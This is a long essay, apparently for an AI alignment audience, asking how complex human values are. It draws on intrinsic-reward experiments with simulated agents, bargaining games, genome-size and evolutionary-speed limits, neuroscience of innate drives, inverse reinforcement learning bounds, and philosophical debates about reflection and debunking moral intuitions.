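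In another version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward again favoured opening boxes. Agents played with the empty boxes, learned where they were and how to reach them, and were ready when the food appeared. Some other rewards made agents keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents ate less than agents with the best reward, which balanced play against eating.

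The second world is smaller and has three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the agent eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent can't see a worm until it reaches the worm's square. It plans its route using a model of the world built from experience. The model doesn't record which corridors the agent has just checked, so the agent keeps expecting food where it once found some.

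Singh and colleagues gave the agent a reward with two parts, one for eating and one for doing something it hadn't done recently in the same place. The second part equalled $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last did that thing there. Repeating an action immediately earned nothing from this part, and repeating it after ten steps earned 0.9. The search put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on novelty. Over 10,000 steps, agents with this reward ate 409 worms on average. Agents rewarded only for eating ate about one, because they usually got stuck, and agents that moved at random ate about 61.

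Agents that cared only about eating did far worse than agents that cared about nothing. This clearly demonstrates the mechanism behind the godshatter argument, since agents selected purely for eating ended up with something like curiosity. However, the worlds are tiny, and Singh and colleagues chose which features a reward could depend on partly because they expected those features to help.

### Extra rewards make up for limits

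Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested when an extra reward helps. They used the same corridors but let the agent see the worm, and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. An agent that couldn't plan at all moved at random whatever its reward. An agent that could plan eight steps ahead, the most it ever needed, did as well as possible with only a reward for eating. Between these extremes, the novelty reward helped a great deal, sometimes as much as planning two more steps ahead.

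When the worm was invisible again, forgetful agents with the best mixed reward ate 0.0745 worms per step. That was about two thirds of the 0.1153 eaten by an agent that could remember which corridors it had checked and plan with that memory. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from its designer's goal.

This agrees with Samuelson and Swinkels, who find that a perfectly informed agent should want only descendants. It also supports Yudkowsky's concession that a pure fitness maximiser is possible in principle. Both models tie the number of useful drives to the number of a creature's shortcomings. This suggests that a lineage with better memory and foresight should come to depend on fewer built-in motives, a prediction that neither paper tests. Humans don't obviously fit it, but we may have kept drives we no longer need, and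 our foresight is still poor in matters such as famine.

### How long are the winning rewards?

Neither winning reward equals fitness, but both are short to describe. In the box world, specifying which of the 54,000 rewards won adds about 16 bits to a description of the experiment. In the corridor world, the winner is one formula with one adjustable number, the ratio of its two weights, because multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change what the agent does. That ratio makes novelty count for about 6.7 times as much as eating.

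These figures partly reflect how Singh and colleagues ran the search. They had only 54,000 candidates, so any winner could be named in 16 bits or fewer. A later paper, *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, points out that such an exhaustive search doesn't scale to larger problems. The descriptions also rely on ready-made concepts such as "hungry" and "half-open". If a genome has to build a detector for each thing that a drive responds to, the detectors may need much longer descriptions than the weights.

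More generally, a difference between drives and fitness doesn't make the drives long to describe. In all these models, the winning drives are the best ones for a particular agent in particular surroundings. Barring ties, a perfect search would find the same winner every time, so the outcome entropy is zero, and any length in the drives' description must come from the agent's limits and the details of its world.

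Real evolution searches imperfectly, and accidents may decide where it stops. The models from the economists and from Singh and colleagues leave out such accidents. They explain why drives differ from fitness, but not how many different sets of drives evolution could have produced.

The simulated rewards also correspond only to evolved drives. The boxes move from one lifetime to the next, so the agents learn where they are, and the reward captures only what stays the same across lifetimes. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) uses the same framework but identifies human values with the concepts that people form from rewarding experiences, which could contain much more than the rewards do.

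### Dividing a cake

Unlike boxes and worms, other people respond to what a person wants, so social drives could settle into several stable patterns. We can count these patterns in a simple bargaining game that the philosopher Brian Skyrms used to study the evolution of justice.

Two strangers find a cake, and each demands a share without knowing what the other will ask for. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both get what they asked for. Otherwise neither gets anything. Suppose everyone inherits a demand of one third, one half or two thirds, and the fractions of the population making these demands are $x$, $y$ and $z$. If people meet at random, the average amounts of cake they get are

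$$\text{one third: } \tfrac13 \qquad \text{one half: } \tfrac12(x+y) \qquad \text{two thirds: } \tfrac23 x.$$

People who get more cake have more children, so demands that earn more than the average become more common.

Suppose pairs of people divide a cake, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole. If almost everyone demands half, they get half. A rare person who demands a third gets a third, and one who demands two thirds gets nothing, so equal division is stable. A population in which half the people demand a third and the other half demand two thirds is also stable. Everyone then gets a third of a cake on average, because two people who demand two thirds get nothing when they meet, and two who demand a third leave some cake uneaten. A rare newcomer who demands half succeeds only against those who demand a third and gets a quarter on average, so selection removes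 such newcomers.

A population's starting mixture determines which of the two outcomes it reaches. The boundary between them runs through an unstable equilibrium at $x = \tfrac12$, $y = \tfrac16$ and $z = \tfrac13$. A population with equal numbers of all three types ends up at equal division, because the greedy do worst at first, and as they decline, demanding half yields more than demanding a third. Tracing the boundary numerically shows that about 70% of possible starting mixtures lead to equal division.

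If all starting mixtures are equally likely, the outcome entropy is a little under 0.9 bits. The exact share hardly matters here, since a process with two possible end states has at most one bit of entropy.

The number is low partly because the model allows few demands. If people can demand any number of tenths from one to nine, the stable outcomes are equal division and four pairings of a modest demand with a greedy one, such as three tenths with seven tenths. Naming one of these five outcomes takes at most 2.3 bits.

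It matters more whether people can tell each other apart. If they notice who arrived first, then "the first to arrive gets seven tenths" is a stable convention, because anyone who departs from it alone does worse. The same is true of any other split based on arrival. If there were ten such cues, including age, size and sex, and eight unequal splits for each, there would be 80 unequal conventions and one equal one. Choosing among these 81 takes up to 6.3 bits. That is still small, but combining cues would quickly increase the number of conventions.

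Other assumptions favour equality. The three-demand model includes an exact half among the options and gives both players the same position and the same claim to the cake. If people always met others who made the same demand, those who asked for half would do best from any starting mixture that included them. The model also describes only what people demand. Someone might ask for half from a sense of justice, a fear of quarrels or habit, and a description of their values would have to distinguish these motives.

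### Being able to walk away

Giving people a choice of partners can remove even the bit that records which outcome evolved. Suppose one person proposes how to split a cake and the other can accept, or leave and find a new partner at a cost $c$, measured as a share of a cake. In each new meeting, both are equally likely to be the one who proposes. Someone who leaves can expect half a cake on average, less the cost of searching, so they should refuse any offer below

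$$\tfrac12 - c.$$

Proposers have no reason to offer more than this. If finding a new partner uses up 5% of the cake, offers settle at 45%, and they approach 50% as that loss shrinks. Starting conditions don't affect the result in this simple version, so the result adds no entropy.

The equal split comes from assuming that everyone is equally likely to propose. If the strong always propose and the weak always receive, a weak person who refuses an offer will get the same offer elsewhere, after the effort of searching for it. The weak therefore never gain by refusing, and offers can fall to almost nothing. The model shows how equal prospects lead to equal shares, but it doesn't explain why our ancestors' prospects would have been equal.

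Even when people have unequal prospects, their rule for sharing can stay short. The rule "offer what your partner could get elsewhere" would produce equal shares among equals and a complicated pattern of unequal shares in a group whose members differ in strength, skill and friends. A description of that pattern could be long, but most of it would be facts about the group.

Suppose human social life had involved a hundred separate problems like the three-demand game, each with two stable solutions. Recording which solutions our ancestors reached would take at most 100 bits, and filling Arbital's 1,000 bytes would take more than 8,000 such problems. But a full description of social drives would also have to state the problems themselves, including who counts as a partner, what counts as a cake, and whether a sick child has the same claim to a share as the person who baked it.

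## How much of human value can the genome specify?

Nobody can count the accidents that shaped human drives, but those drives pass from parent to child mainly through DNA, whose length is known. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each can be any of four letters and so takes two bits to record, for a total of about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes.

Most of those letters seem to have no function that selection preserves. A common estimate is that about a tenth are functional, which leaves some 78 megabytes. Some functional letters also carry less than their full two bits. Three letters of a gene can be arranged in 64 ways, which would be worth six bits, but cells translate these into only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, worth about 4.4 bits.

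The size of the genome doesn't by itself show that whatever evolution built into human motivation must be fairly simple, though several writers on alignment infer this from such figures. Arbital's imaginary specification of worthwhile happiness was 1,000 bytes long, and the 78 megabytes of functional genome could hold 78,000 specifications of that length. The genome also has to specify a liver and an immune system, but if only 1% of the functional part concerned motives, that would still be 780 kilobytes.

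### How fast selection can add information

The limit would be tighter if selection could fill the genome only slowly. To measure this, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, compare the probability $\psi(g)$ of finding a genome $g$ when selection acts with its probability $\varphi(g)$ when only mutation and chance do. The information that selection has put into the genome is

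$$D = \sum_g \psi(g)\,\log_2\frac{\psi(g)}{\varphi(g)}.$$

If selection makes one letter certain at a position where all four would otherwise be equally likely, it adds two bits. If it raises one letter's chance from 25% to 40% and lowers the others to 20% each, it adds about 0.08 bits, so 25 such positions hold about two bits. Hledík and colleagues also prove that selection can't put more information into an organism's traits than into its genes. A limit on $D$ therefore also limits how precisely selection can specify drives.

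In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura put the maximum at one bit per generation, assuming that a population doubles in each generation before selection cuts it back. Robert Worden derived a similar limit in 1995 and extended it to species that reproduce sexually. As Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates it, a species whose couples have $N$ children on average can gain at most about

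$$\log_2\frac{N}{2}$$

bits per generation over the long run. Only two of the $N$ children can replace their parents if the population is to stay the same size. With four children per couple, selection discards half the candidates, which is worth one bit, and with sixteen it discards seven eighths, which is worth three.

Worden measures information in traits instead of DNA. A population gains one bit if it goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to entirely blue-eyed, or if it halves the spread of its body weights. The limit on how much information a population can gain per generation covers all traits together, so he expects the brain's design to gain less than one bit per generation. He concludes that the human brain gained very little new design information in the past two million years compared with what mammalian brains already contained.

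Two million years is about 100,000 generations of 20 years, so at one bit per generation the total could reach 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes. This is tiny compared with the genome, but enough for a dozen copies of Arbital's specification. Hunger, fear and care for the young are also far older than two million years, so most human drives had much longer to develop.

### Whether sex removes the limit

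The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999. In his model, a genome has $G$ positions, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation, and the fitter half survives. If $G$ is 10,000 and the positions are set at random, genomes average 5,000 good ones with a standard deviation of 50, so the fitter half averages about 40 more good positions than the whole population.

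Without sex, the survivors' descendants soon become near-copies of one another. Selection then has almost no variation to act on except new mutations, and the population gains about one bit per generation. With sex, children combine different parts of their parents' genomes, which restores the variation and lets the population make another large gain in the next generation. Each gain is on the order of $\sqrt G$ bits, where $G$ is the number of bits in the genome that matter. If $G$ is 100 million, the population gains roughly 10,000 bits per generation.

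Worden thinks MacKay's model is irrelevant to real organisms because fitness behaves more like a product than a sum. For example, a chain of chemical reactions stops if one enzyme fails. But selection in MacKay's model only ranks individuals and keeps the top half, and ranking them by a product of positive numbers gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms. Worden's objection is strong only where one broken part disables the others, or where a change helps only when combined with several others. That is probably true of building a new organ, but adjusting how much people like fat or fear heights may be closer to adding up many small effects. Hledík and colleagues note that this pattern is common for genetic influences, and they find that selection accumulates information most efficiently when each position in the genome has only a weak effect.

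Their own bound on the gain in one generation is

$$\Delta D \le k N \langle C \rangle,$$

where $D$ now measures how far selection has shaped the frequencies of genotypes in the whole population. $N$ is the population size, $k$ is 1 without sex and 2 when selection acts on both parents, and $\langle C \rangle$ is a measure of how much fitness varies. A sexual population of 10,000 with $\langle C \rangle$ at 0.01 could gain at most 200 bits per generation. This is much more than Worden allows, but it is a ceiling, and actual populations may stay far below it.

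In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky tried to calculate a limit on how much genetic information selection can maintain, rather than how fast selection can add it. Copying errors damage about one letter in 100 million per generation, and selection has to remove the damage. He assumed that each death or failure to reproduce removes one harmful mutation, and that mammals have about one bit of selection available per generation. On those assumptions, selection can maintain only 100 million meaningful letters, or 25 megabytes.

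His own simulation didn't confirm this. When Wei Dai rewrote it, the amount of information that selection could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate, because sex gives some individuals many more harmful mutations than others, so one death can remove many at once. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) also gives a limit of up to $1/\mu^2$ positions with free recombination, compared with about $1/\mu$ without sex, where $\mu$ is the mutation rate per position. At one error in 100 million, the limit with free recombination is $10^{16}$ positions, about three million times the length of the human genome, so it sets no useful limit.

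Yudkowsky added a note asking readers not to cite his calculation. He still thought that a gain of about one bit per generation fitted the history of life, and that the discovery of fewer than 25,000 protein-coding genes supported the general idea of a limit. People still cite the 25-megabyte figure, but the functional tenth of the genome is three times as large.

These limits concern what selection specifies. Chance can lengthen a full description of the genome faster, because a letter that changed by accident belongs in that description even though it carries no information in Hledík and colleagues' sense. At the error rate Yudkowsky used, each copy of the genome picks up about 30 new mutations per generation, and a lineage accumulates neutral changes about as fast as they arise. Over 100,000 generations, it would accumulate about three million changes, mostly in DNA that does nothing.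 Nobody knows what proportion of them affected human values, but if one in 3,750 had added ten bits to what people care about, that would be enough for Arbital's 1,000 bytes.

### Does the genome need a decoder?

To build a human, DNA needs an egg cell to read it, a womb and the laws of chemistry. A lizard's DNA in a human egg would presumably not produce a lizard. Something's Kolmogorov complexity depends on the language used to describe it, so critics of the small-genome argument ask why whatever reads the genome shouldn't count as part of the description.

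Defenders reply with an analogy to Minecraft, a computer game that generates a whole landscape from a number called a seed. If it takes 100 bits to specify a particular arrangement of blocks at a particular spot, a player would have to try about $2^{100}$ seeds to find it, because the generator, though elaborate, doesn't favour that arrangement over any other. Similarly, working out how a protein folds is very hard, but the rules of chemistry are the same for all proteins and don't favour the useful ones.

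For example, the brain reduces the body's heat production when food is short. Nothing about proteins makes this connection likelier than one that gives starving animals goosebumps, so the genome has to specify it. If $D$ now stands for a person's evolved drives, $G$ for the genome and $M$ for everything that turns a genome into a person, then

$$K(D) \le K(G) + K(M) + c.$$

$M$ may be long, but most of it is the same for any mammal, so it can't account for much that is specific to human motives.

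The objection has more force when $M$ includes the surroundings in which a child grows up. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, pointed out in the 1980s that a genome can leave out whatever every child is sure to encounter. It doesn't need to specify how objects fall if infants can watch them fall. A drive that relies on such regularities gets part of its content from the world, and a description of the drive for someone who doesn't know that world would have to include that part. The 78-megabyte limit therefore applies to $K(D \mid M)$, which is the right quantity for a programmer who lives in the same world as the child.

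### Generators and what they generate

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues from the genome's size that humans have a short list of innate sources of value. In a recorded talk, he estimates that whatever generates human values, apart from the environment, is no more complex than tens or hundreds of things like a crude face detector. He reaches this estimate partly by excluding genes that do general biological work, such as those humans share with plants.

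Wentworth accepts Arbital's thesis that human values have no short description, but argues that the generators that produce values from large amounts of experience are fairly simple. He thinks an AI with the same generators and similar experience could arrive at human values, give or take the ordinary differences between people who grow up in similar surroundings. In the notation of conditional complexity, his view is that $K(\text{values})$ is large but $K(\text{values} \mid \text{experience})$ is fairly small.

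One objection to his estimate is that ordinary biology affects values too. Thyroid disorders change people's moods, and people would probably care about different things if they felt no pain or went through adolescence in two days. Including these effects lengthens a description of someone's values less than it seems to. Building a thyroid gland takes many genes, but the description needs only the gland's effect on mood.

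A better objection is that nobody knows what share of the genome concerns motives. In a map of gene activity in the human brain, more than 80% of genes were active in at least one of 190 brain structures, and many of these genes also work elsewhere in the body. So there is no separate set of "value genes" to count. The genome has room for tens or hundreds of simple detectors, but also for many thousands.

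### A part that learns and a part that steers

Anatomy gives a better idea of how much is innate. In a theory described in the magazine Asterisk, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem, mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, can do little at birth and builds its model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely fixed and produces the rewards and other signals that the learning subsystem learns from.

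The steering subsystem has simple senses of its own. Its superior colliculus responds to movement, threats and faces before the cortex has learned what a face is. But the subsystem has no concept of a colleague or a scientist, so the theory has to explain how people can feel shame at making a mistake in front of a scientist they admire.

Byrnes proposes circuits he calls Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem, using whatever activity in the learning subsystem is informative. His best-developed example is laughter. In his account, the genome specifies circuits that make a baby laugh when there are mild signs of danger but no real threat, as in tickling. An assessor learns which situations lead to laughter, and as the child gains new concepts from experience, it comes to respond to teasing and jokes.

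*Asterisk* reports that researchers have found circuits for this kind of laughter in tickled rats. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes locates most innate motivation. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send different signals to different parts of the fly's learning centre. The *Asterisk* article describes the details of the theory as far from validated. To the extent that this evidence supports Byrnes, it also suggests that innate motives are intricate, and he expects hundreds or even thousands of different signals.

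Byrnes guesses that the innate reward system would take thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal version of a computer program) and that everything an adult likes or wants would take millions or billions. He points out that humans have some 25,000 genes but roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. No one has written the code, but 5,000 lines would fill about 100 pages, so even the reward system, the simpler of the two, would fail Arbital's test of fitting on one page of Python.

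### Can genes refer to what a brain has learned?

Shard theory, which the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, assumes an even cruder innate part. On their account, simple reward circuits are innate, and human values are the many habits of thought and action that those rewards reinforce in particular situations. They argue that the genome can't directly make anyone afraid of death as an abstract idea, because children learn the concept of death and the neurons that represent it differ between brains, so no gene could connect those neurons to fear in advance.

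The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied that a genome never has to find anything in an adult brain. A genetic variant alters development slightly and spreads if the altered animal does better. If Pope and Turner were right, he argued, genes could not build a spine or a retina either.

A retina and the circuit for blinking each develop in the same place in every embryo, without any learning. Pope and Turner are asking a different question, which is how genes could build a motive that depends on something the child has yet to learn. For example, nobody is born wanting banknotes, and the genome contains nothing about money. Turner agreed with Miller that evolution has shaped people to be afraid in deadly situations, but denied that it did so with a circuit that responds only to the thought of death. Byrnes's assessors offer one way for genes to influence learned concepts without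 having to locate them.

Miller's other evidence comes from behaviour genetics, which estimates how much of the variation between people is associated with genetic differences. A 2015 review of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, found an average heritability of 0.49. The family people grew up in usually made little difference. Political, religious and moral attitudes are also moderately heritable. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Miller thinks shard theory implies instead that genetic influence should fade after birth.

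But heritability measures how much of the variation in a trait comes from genetic differences, not how much genetic information the trait requires. Having two feet has a heritability near zero, because most people with fewer than two lost one in an accident, although building feet takes many genes. Conversely, suppose that one gene with two versions, each carried by half the population, made some people enjoy company more. It might account for much of the variation in party-going, church attendance and choice of job, yet it would add only one bit to a description of each person. Hundreds of heritable values could come from a few such genetic differences.

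The rise with age also fits a theory of innate rewards and learned values, since people may need years to find the ways of living that suit their rewards. Pope said he roughly expected genes to explain about half the variation in a typical trait. Miller's evidence does count against the view that all people start with the same few rewards and that their values otherwise depend on upbringing.

The genome allows a description of evolved drives anywhere from a few lines to several megabytes long, and the speed limits on evolution are too disputed to narrow that range much. The best evidence of where the drives fall in that range is anatomical, and it suggests many pages. That would make evolved drives complex by Arbital's standard, though much simpler than everything an adult cares about.

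### What experience adds

A 2026 LessWrong post, *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, argues that evolution compressed motivation into a few narrow channels so that small genetic changes could alter behaviour without disrupting everything else. On this view, the inconsistency of human values is a sign of this compression, which also makes it possible for a machine to learn those values.

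The post supports this with a result about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and infers what they are trying to achieve. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, two computer scientists, assumed that a person's reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features of a situation. They proved that the program can match the person's performance to within $\epsilon$, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, if it sees

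$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

separate demonstrations. The number $\gamma$ says how much the future counts, and a value of 0.99 corresponds to looking about 100 steps ahead. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1 and $\delta$ at 0.05, ten features take about 120 million demonstrations, and 1,000 features take about 21 billion. The post concludes that complex values would be hopeless to learn, while a reduction of roughly 200 times might make the problem tractable.

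The formula doesn't support that conclusion, because it gives a number of demonstrations that is sufficient but may not be necessary. A better method might learn 1,000 features from far fewer. The post also proposes a test. If values have about ten dimensions, predictions of someone's choices should improve little after about 150 comparisons between pairs of options.

Even a successful test would show only that there are few dimensions. Each one could still need a long description. Suppose a judge scores novels on plot and style. The scores have two dimensions, but explaining what counts as good style could fill a book. Critics of the post raised the same problem about the few directions that seem to represent goodness inside language models. The author agreed that describing each dimension could take a lot of information, though not an unlimited amount.

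Another critic objected that a short reward function doesn't limit the length of what a mind learns from it, because experience contributes too. If $L$ is a person's learned values, $D$ their evolved drives, $A$ the brain's way of learning and $E$ their experience, then

$$K(L) \le K(D) + K(A) + K(E) + c.$$

The genome mainly limits $K(D)$ and $K(A)$, while $K(E)$ keeps growing throughout life. For example, picking out one person from eight billion takes 33 bits, so recording which 30 people someone loves takes about 1,000 bits, none of which are in the genome. The critic also pointed out that any effective learner needs a preference for simple solutions, so a tendency towards simple values could exist without a genetic bottleneck. He thinks human values are not particularly simple, but aren't so large that they fill the brain.

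Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, is compatible with this, though it seems at first to contradict it. He argues that learning can overcome the limit on how fast selection transfers information to the genome, but that learned behaviour can't be more complex than the reward signals behind it. That limit can be very high even if the innate rule is short, because a short rule can produce a long series of signals, just as a thermometer in a changeable climate produces a long record. A child who received one bit of reward information in every waking second for 20 years would receive about 420 million bits, or 53 megabytes, two thirds as much as the functional part of the genome, although much of it would be repetitive.

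The size of the genome therefore sets no useful limit on how complex learned values can be. Byrnes guesses that a description of them would be between a thousand and a million times as long as a description of the drives that helped to produce them, but it could still be fairly short for someone who already has a record of the person's life.

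## Would values become simpler on reflection?

An adult's learned values may need a very long description, but people don't endorse everything they want. Someone may crave cigarettes and wish they didn't. Arbital's thesis is closest to a claim about reflective values, the ones a person would endorse after careful thought. In 2011 Wei Dai argued on LessWrong that evolution's messiness gives no particular reason to think reflective values are complex.

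Dai granted that people's apparent values are complex, but he thought that much of what looks like a value could be mere behaviour that people would discard after enough reflection. If the godshatter argument covered reflective values, anyone who believes their own values are simple would be mistaken. Dai thought nobody had a working argument for that. This left only the weaker claim that people who think their values are simple make plans that *other* people would find bad. He argued only that a person who judges their own values to be simple might be right, not that human values are simple.

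### Boredom, sympathy and values that defend themselves

One commenter asked whether Dai would give up boredom, sympathy for other conscious people, or the wish not to have an outside agent optimise him too hard. Dai thought he might. He sometimes wished he got bored less easily. He found that he would object to a future in which everyone enjoyed the same thing over and over because he was averse to whatever looks too easy. That aversion probably came from a wish to show others that he liked a challenge, and he didn't want to base his preferences on that. The longer he thought about sympathy, the less clear it became why he should keep it.

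This is one person's guess about where his thinking would lead, and other people might think just as carefully and keep both. Dai also argued more generally that people have to create preferences out of their intuitions, so they need a reason for including each candidate. If people instead kept every value they had no reason to drop, most of Yudkowsky's thousand shards would probably survive. But someone who values only pleasure can't give a further reason for valuing it, so Dai's rule would exclude even that simple value unless some values are exempt.

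Another commenter thought that reflection mostly ranks values and rarely deletes them. He approved of writing his novel more than reading funny websites, but he had no objection to the websites after a good day's writing. He also remembered deciding, on reflection, that the disapproving part of his mind was a prude. If he is right, reflection could even lengthen a description of human values by adding priorities and conditions.

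Some values also make people unwilling to give them up. People who want to protect those they love don't want to lose that desire, so they will resist any line of thought that would end it. An opponent replied that beliefs can have the same effect, and that this is a poor reason to keep them. That is a good reply if reflection is a search for moral truth. But if a person's reflective values are whatever that person would end up endorsing, their resistance helps determine what those values are.

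### How much a simple theory leaves open

Classic utilitarianism is the view that people should do whatever produces the most happiness overall. One of Dai's critics listed questions that utilitarians still have to answer, even though their theory looks short. Does running two identical copies of a happy mind do twice as much good as running one? If a program represents its pleasure as a number, does storing a number ten times as large make the program matter ten times as much? How should anyone compare infinitely large worlds?

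Different answers can lead to very different choices. Suppose one world has 10 billion people with a happiness of 8 each and another has 100 billion with a happiness of 1 each. The second has the larger total, 100 billion against 80 billion, but the first has the higher average.

Dai answered that this makes all values complex, including those of a machine that maximises pleasure, so it doesn't show that human values are much more complex than the machine's. The number of open questions doesn't add much length either. Answering twenty questions with eight possible answers each would take only 60 bits, compared with the 8,000 bits in Arbital's example.

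The definitions are a bigger problem. The critic pointed out that after sixty years of work, utilitarians had no criteria for pleasure, pain or preference precise enough to program, and that there is no ready-made list of such criteria to choose from. Dai replied that utilitarians had little reason to be so precise until recently, and that brain science might help. He also suggested that someone with no intuitions about one of these questions may be indifferent to the answer rather than uncertain about it, in which case the shortest answer would do.

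The same critic thought that a desire for varied experiences is hardly more arbitrary than any version of hedonism specific enough to answer all the questions. He therefore expected that people would, on reflection, either keep both or reject both.

### Does reflection end in one place?

Dai took his picture of reflection from Yudkowsky. In this picture, people have intuitions about particular cases, and higher-level intuitions about how to settle conflicts and turn judgements into principles, and they revise each intuition in light of the others. Dai pointed out that two people who start with different intuitions, especially higher-level ones, could easily end up with different values. The commenter who had asked about boredom reached a similar conclusion by imagining people who can rewrite their own minds. He would start by strengthening his safeguards against simplification and Dai would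 start by weakening his, so each would end up with what he had favoured at the start.

The commenter concluded that this notion of reflection was almost useless for building an AI. Dai agreed that the end point might not be unique, but this didn't hurt his argument. If reflection leads people to different values, someone with a strong intuition that morality must be simple may end up with simple values and someone else with complicated ones, without either being wrong about their own values.

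But another commenter doubted that the intuition in favour of simplicity would survive reflection, partly because the usual arguments for simple hypotheses apply to facts and not to values. This seems a strong point. Astronomers prefer a short law of planetary motion because short laws that fit past observations tend to predict new ones. A short account of what to care about makes no such predictions, unless there are moral facts for it to get right. Dai has since written that finding the right way to reflect on values seems to require a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy works, and that the solution would have to be convincing enough for everyone to agree on it.

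### Setting aside evolved intuitions

Moral philosophers have a similar dispute. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI and ethics, describes the standard practice as fitting a curve to one's intuitions, with different ethicists giving up different amounts of accuracy for simpler principles. Suppose a simple theory gets 10% of someone's 10,000 moral intuitions wrong. Recording which ones it gets wrong takes about 4,700 bits, which may be far more than it takes to state the theory. A description of the person's values can leave out these mismatches if they are errors, but not if they are part of what the person values.

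Much of the argument concerns two imaginary cases. In the first, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can throw a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people approve of throwing the switch. In the second, you can save the five only by pushing a large stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path, and most people think this is wrong.

One proposed explanation is that pushing the man uses him as a means, while the person on the side track dies as a side effect. But in one variant, the side track rejoins the main line before the five, so diverting the trolley saves them only because the body of the person on the side track stops it. Most people approve of diverting it even though this also uses a person as a means. Other principles have met similar counterexamples, and each repair makes the principle longer.

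In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, the psychologist Joshua Greene explains the intuitions instead of looking for a principle to justify them. He argues that our ancestors could hurt one another at close range for millions of years, so the thought of shoving someone to their death sets off an emotional alarm. The thought of killing someone by flipping a railway switch does not, because our ancestors encountered nothing like it. In brain scans, people who considered close-up harms showed more activity in areas associated with emotion. The few who approved of such harms to save more lives took longer to answer.

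In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer argues that it makes no moral difference that one way of killing was possible a million years ago and another only in the last two centuries. He sees little point in building a moral theory to match intuitions that come from this evolutionary history. Without those intuitions, he thinks, one principle about saving lives covers both trolley cases, and people should push the stranger as well as throw the switch.

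Singer still needs at least one intuition, that five deaths are worse than one. He argues that evolution didn't produce it, because selection gives people no general concern for strangers, and suggests that it is a rational intuition. But even if natural selection didn't produce it, it may not have come from reason. Singer discounts some attitudes, such as those to abortion, partly because people may have inherited them from a Christian society. Critics have replied that impartial concern for everyone belongs to the same heritage. Singer accepts that the brain scans can't prove any moral view by themselves, and calls his argument only a sketch.

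Singer is also wary of reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment of principles and judgements that Dai had in mind. He objects that the method, as the philosopher John Rawls presented it, treats intuitions as data about what we ought to do. A defender can widen the method to take account of where intuitions come from, and Singer does not object to a version wide enough to let people reject all their ordinary moral beliefs. But he thinks a method that wide is "close to vacuous". It would also leave open whether the resulting values are simple.

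### What the debunking argument removes

Greene criticises deontology, the family of theories that emphasise rights and duties which hold even when violating them would do more good. He compares deontologists to a woman called Alice, who says she is attracted to men by their wit, charm and kindness. Her friend notices that she has liked every date who was at least six foot four and nobody shorter. The friend can suspect that Alice's reasons are rationalisations without examining each one. Greene thinks that deontologists' theories track their emotions, just as Alice's taste tracks height.

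Greene's account of punishment closely resembles the godshatter argument. On this account, selection gave people a direct desire to punish cheats, which they feel even when punishment does no good, rather than a desire for the benefits of cooperation and an understanding that punishment secures them. Greene thinks such a by-product is unlikely to match an independent truth about what wrongdoers deserve. He concludes that a "hodgepodge of emotional dispositions" drives moral judgement, and that almost certainly no coherent theory can accommodate all our intuitions.

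Greene accepts something very like Yudkowsky's premise, but he infers that the patchwork is a bad guide to what is right, while Yudkowsky infers that a specification of value has to be long.

Greene argues against deontologists who claim that reason discovers rights and duties, and evolved, alarm-like emotions are indeed unlikely to detect such truths. But someone who simply cares about seeing wrongdoers punished, without claiming that reason requires it, hasn't made a mistake that he can expose. Greene also denies that evolutionary by-products are automatically misguided, giving the examples of loving an adopted child and using birth control. His argument therefore can't reduce a person's values to a few unless that person already thinks that values have to meet a standard outside human feeling.

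The argument also simplifies only part of morality. If there are no rights or duties and people should just bring about the best outcome, they still need to know which outcomes are best, and Arbital's thesis is mainly about that question. Greene describes consequentialist thinking, which judges acts by their results, as weighing considerations, nearly all of which count for some amount. Someone who weighed all eighteen entries on Frankena's list this way would have no rule against pushing a stranger off a bridge to save more lives, but would still need to define friendship, beauty and adventure and decide how much each matters.

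To shorten that list, a critic would have to debunk the goods as well as the duties. Love of friends and a taste for adventure presumably have evolutionary explanations, but the pleasantness of pleasure does too, so a critic who rejects those goods on evolutionary grounds and keeps pleasure on the list needs a reason for the exception.

### Several basic principles

W. D. Ross, a British philosopher of the early twentieth century, held that there are several basic duties, not all derived from one, such as keeping promises, making amends and not harming others. He had no formula for ranking them when they conflict and left that to judgement. He thought people can directly grasp the truth of these duties, which makes him the kind of philosopher Greene wants to debunk.

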